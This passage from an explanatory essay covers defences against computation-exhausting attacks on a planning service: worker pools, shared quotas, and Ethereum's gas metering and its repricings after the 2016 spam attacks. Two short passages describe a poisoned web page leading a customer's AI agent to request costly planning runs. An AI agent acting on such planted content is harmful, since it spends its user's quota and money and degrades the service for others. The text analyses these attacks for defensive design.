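Separate worker pools protect the service without requiring it to identify the attacker. The service could use three planners for runs of up to ten seconds and move anything longer to the fourth. At one second each, the 9,980 honest requests in the earlier example need less than three hours of planning time a day, and the three planners provide 72 hours. Requests that need more than ten seconds still share the fourth planner with the attacks, and that planner may sit idle when there are no attacks.

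All of these rules need a shared record of use when a service runs on several servers. If ten servers each enforce a 600-second quota on their own, a customer can use 6,000 seconds. Khan therefore recommends a separate quota service for systems with many users.

Per-user quotas also fail if the attack comes from a web page, because an honest customer whose agent reads the page uses up their own quota. A limit on the total computation all agents may use on material from one website or tool server would contain the attack better.

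### Charging for computation on Ethereum

Operators can also charge users for the computation their requests cause. Ethereum, a public network on which anyone can run small programs called smart contracts, has done this for more than ten years. Many computers repeat every run to check the result, so a slow program slows them all. To discourage slow programs, Ethereum measures computation in units called gas and charges users for each unit.

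Perez and Livshits (2020) illustrate this in *Broken Metre* with a program that multiplies two numbers and stores the result. The program uses 3 gas for each of three loads (the two numbers and a storage address), 5 for the multiplication and 20,000 for the storage. A fixed charge of 21,000 brings the total to 41,014 gas. The sender offers a price per unit of gas and pays even if the run fails. Each block, a batch of transactions that the network processes together, also has a gas limit.

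Contracts can call other contracts, so gas works as a hierarchical budget. *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) limits a called contract to 63/64 of the gas its caller has left. After 340 nested calls, less than 0.5% of the original gas remains, so deeply nested calls run out of gas by themselves.

This protection depends on accurate prices. In September 2016, an attacker exploited an instruction that looked up the size of another contract's code. The instruction cost only 20 gas but could require a slow disk read. *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016) reports that about 50,000 of these reads made some blocks take 20 to 60 seconds to check, and that the network produced blocks at a half to a third of its normal rate. Based on the prices Perez and Livshits give, the 50,000 reads would have cost less than 34 cents at the January 2020 exchange rate.

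As an emergency measure, Buterin asked users to cut the gas limit per block to about a third. This made hostile blocks faster to check but left less room for legitimate transactions.

Soon afterwards, an attacker used another instruction, which deleted a contract and cost no gas. *A Survey on the Security of Blockchain Systems* (2018) reports that this created about 19 million empty accounts, which had to be stored in every full copy of the network's records. In *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, Swende (2016) announced two changes to the network's rules, one to correct the prices and another to remove the empty accounts. The price of a lookup rose from 20 to 700 gas, and the price of a deletion rose from zero to 5,000, plus 25,000 if it created an account.

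The new prices matched storage use better, but not processor time. Perez and Livshits found that the correlation between gas and storage rose from 0.78 to 0.91 after the change, while the correlation between gas and processor time fell from 0.53 to 0.51. Division had the same gas price as multiplication, although it took about five times as long. The researchers then used a genetic algorithm to find contracts that ran on average 100 times slower than typical ones. One block within the gas limit took about 93 seconds to run.

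Ethereum has had to revise its gas prices and limits repeatedly. *EIP-2929*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, described the 2016 increases as too small and raised the prices of reading stored data about threefold. *Fusaka Update* (Wahrstätter, 2025) announced a limit of about 16.8 million gas per transaction, because a single transaction could previously use a block's entire 45 million. *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) describes another round of price changes, which will break a small number of contracts that rely on the old prices.

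### Metering a planner

A planning service can also charge for each operation, deduct the maximum charge in advance and keep it when it finds no plan. But setting a fixed price for each expanded state would repeat Ethereum's mistake, because the time per state can vary a thousandfold with the number of registered addresses. Ethereum needs fixed prices because computers of different speeds must calculate the same charge for every operation. A delivery company runs its own planners, so it can charge for the processor time and memory each run uses.

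Customers would find planning charges harder to predict than gas. A user can estimate a transaction's gas by simulating the transaction, but simulating a planning run takes as long as the run itself. The company could let customers set a maximum charge and return the best plan found for that amount. Some customers would pay and get no plan, which may be hard to explain when the request looked ordinary.

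The charge may also be too low to deter an attack. At 3 cents per core-hour, an attacker who keeps 600 cores busy would pay $18 an hour, while the company might lose far more in missed deliveries. The company would have to raise the price when other customers are waiting, and honest customers with hard requests would pay more too.

On Ethereum, the person who sends a transaction pays for it. But if a poisoned web page makes a delivery agent plan for longer, the customer whose agent opened the page pays for the extra planning, not the person who wrote the page.
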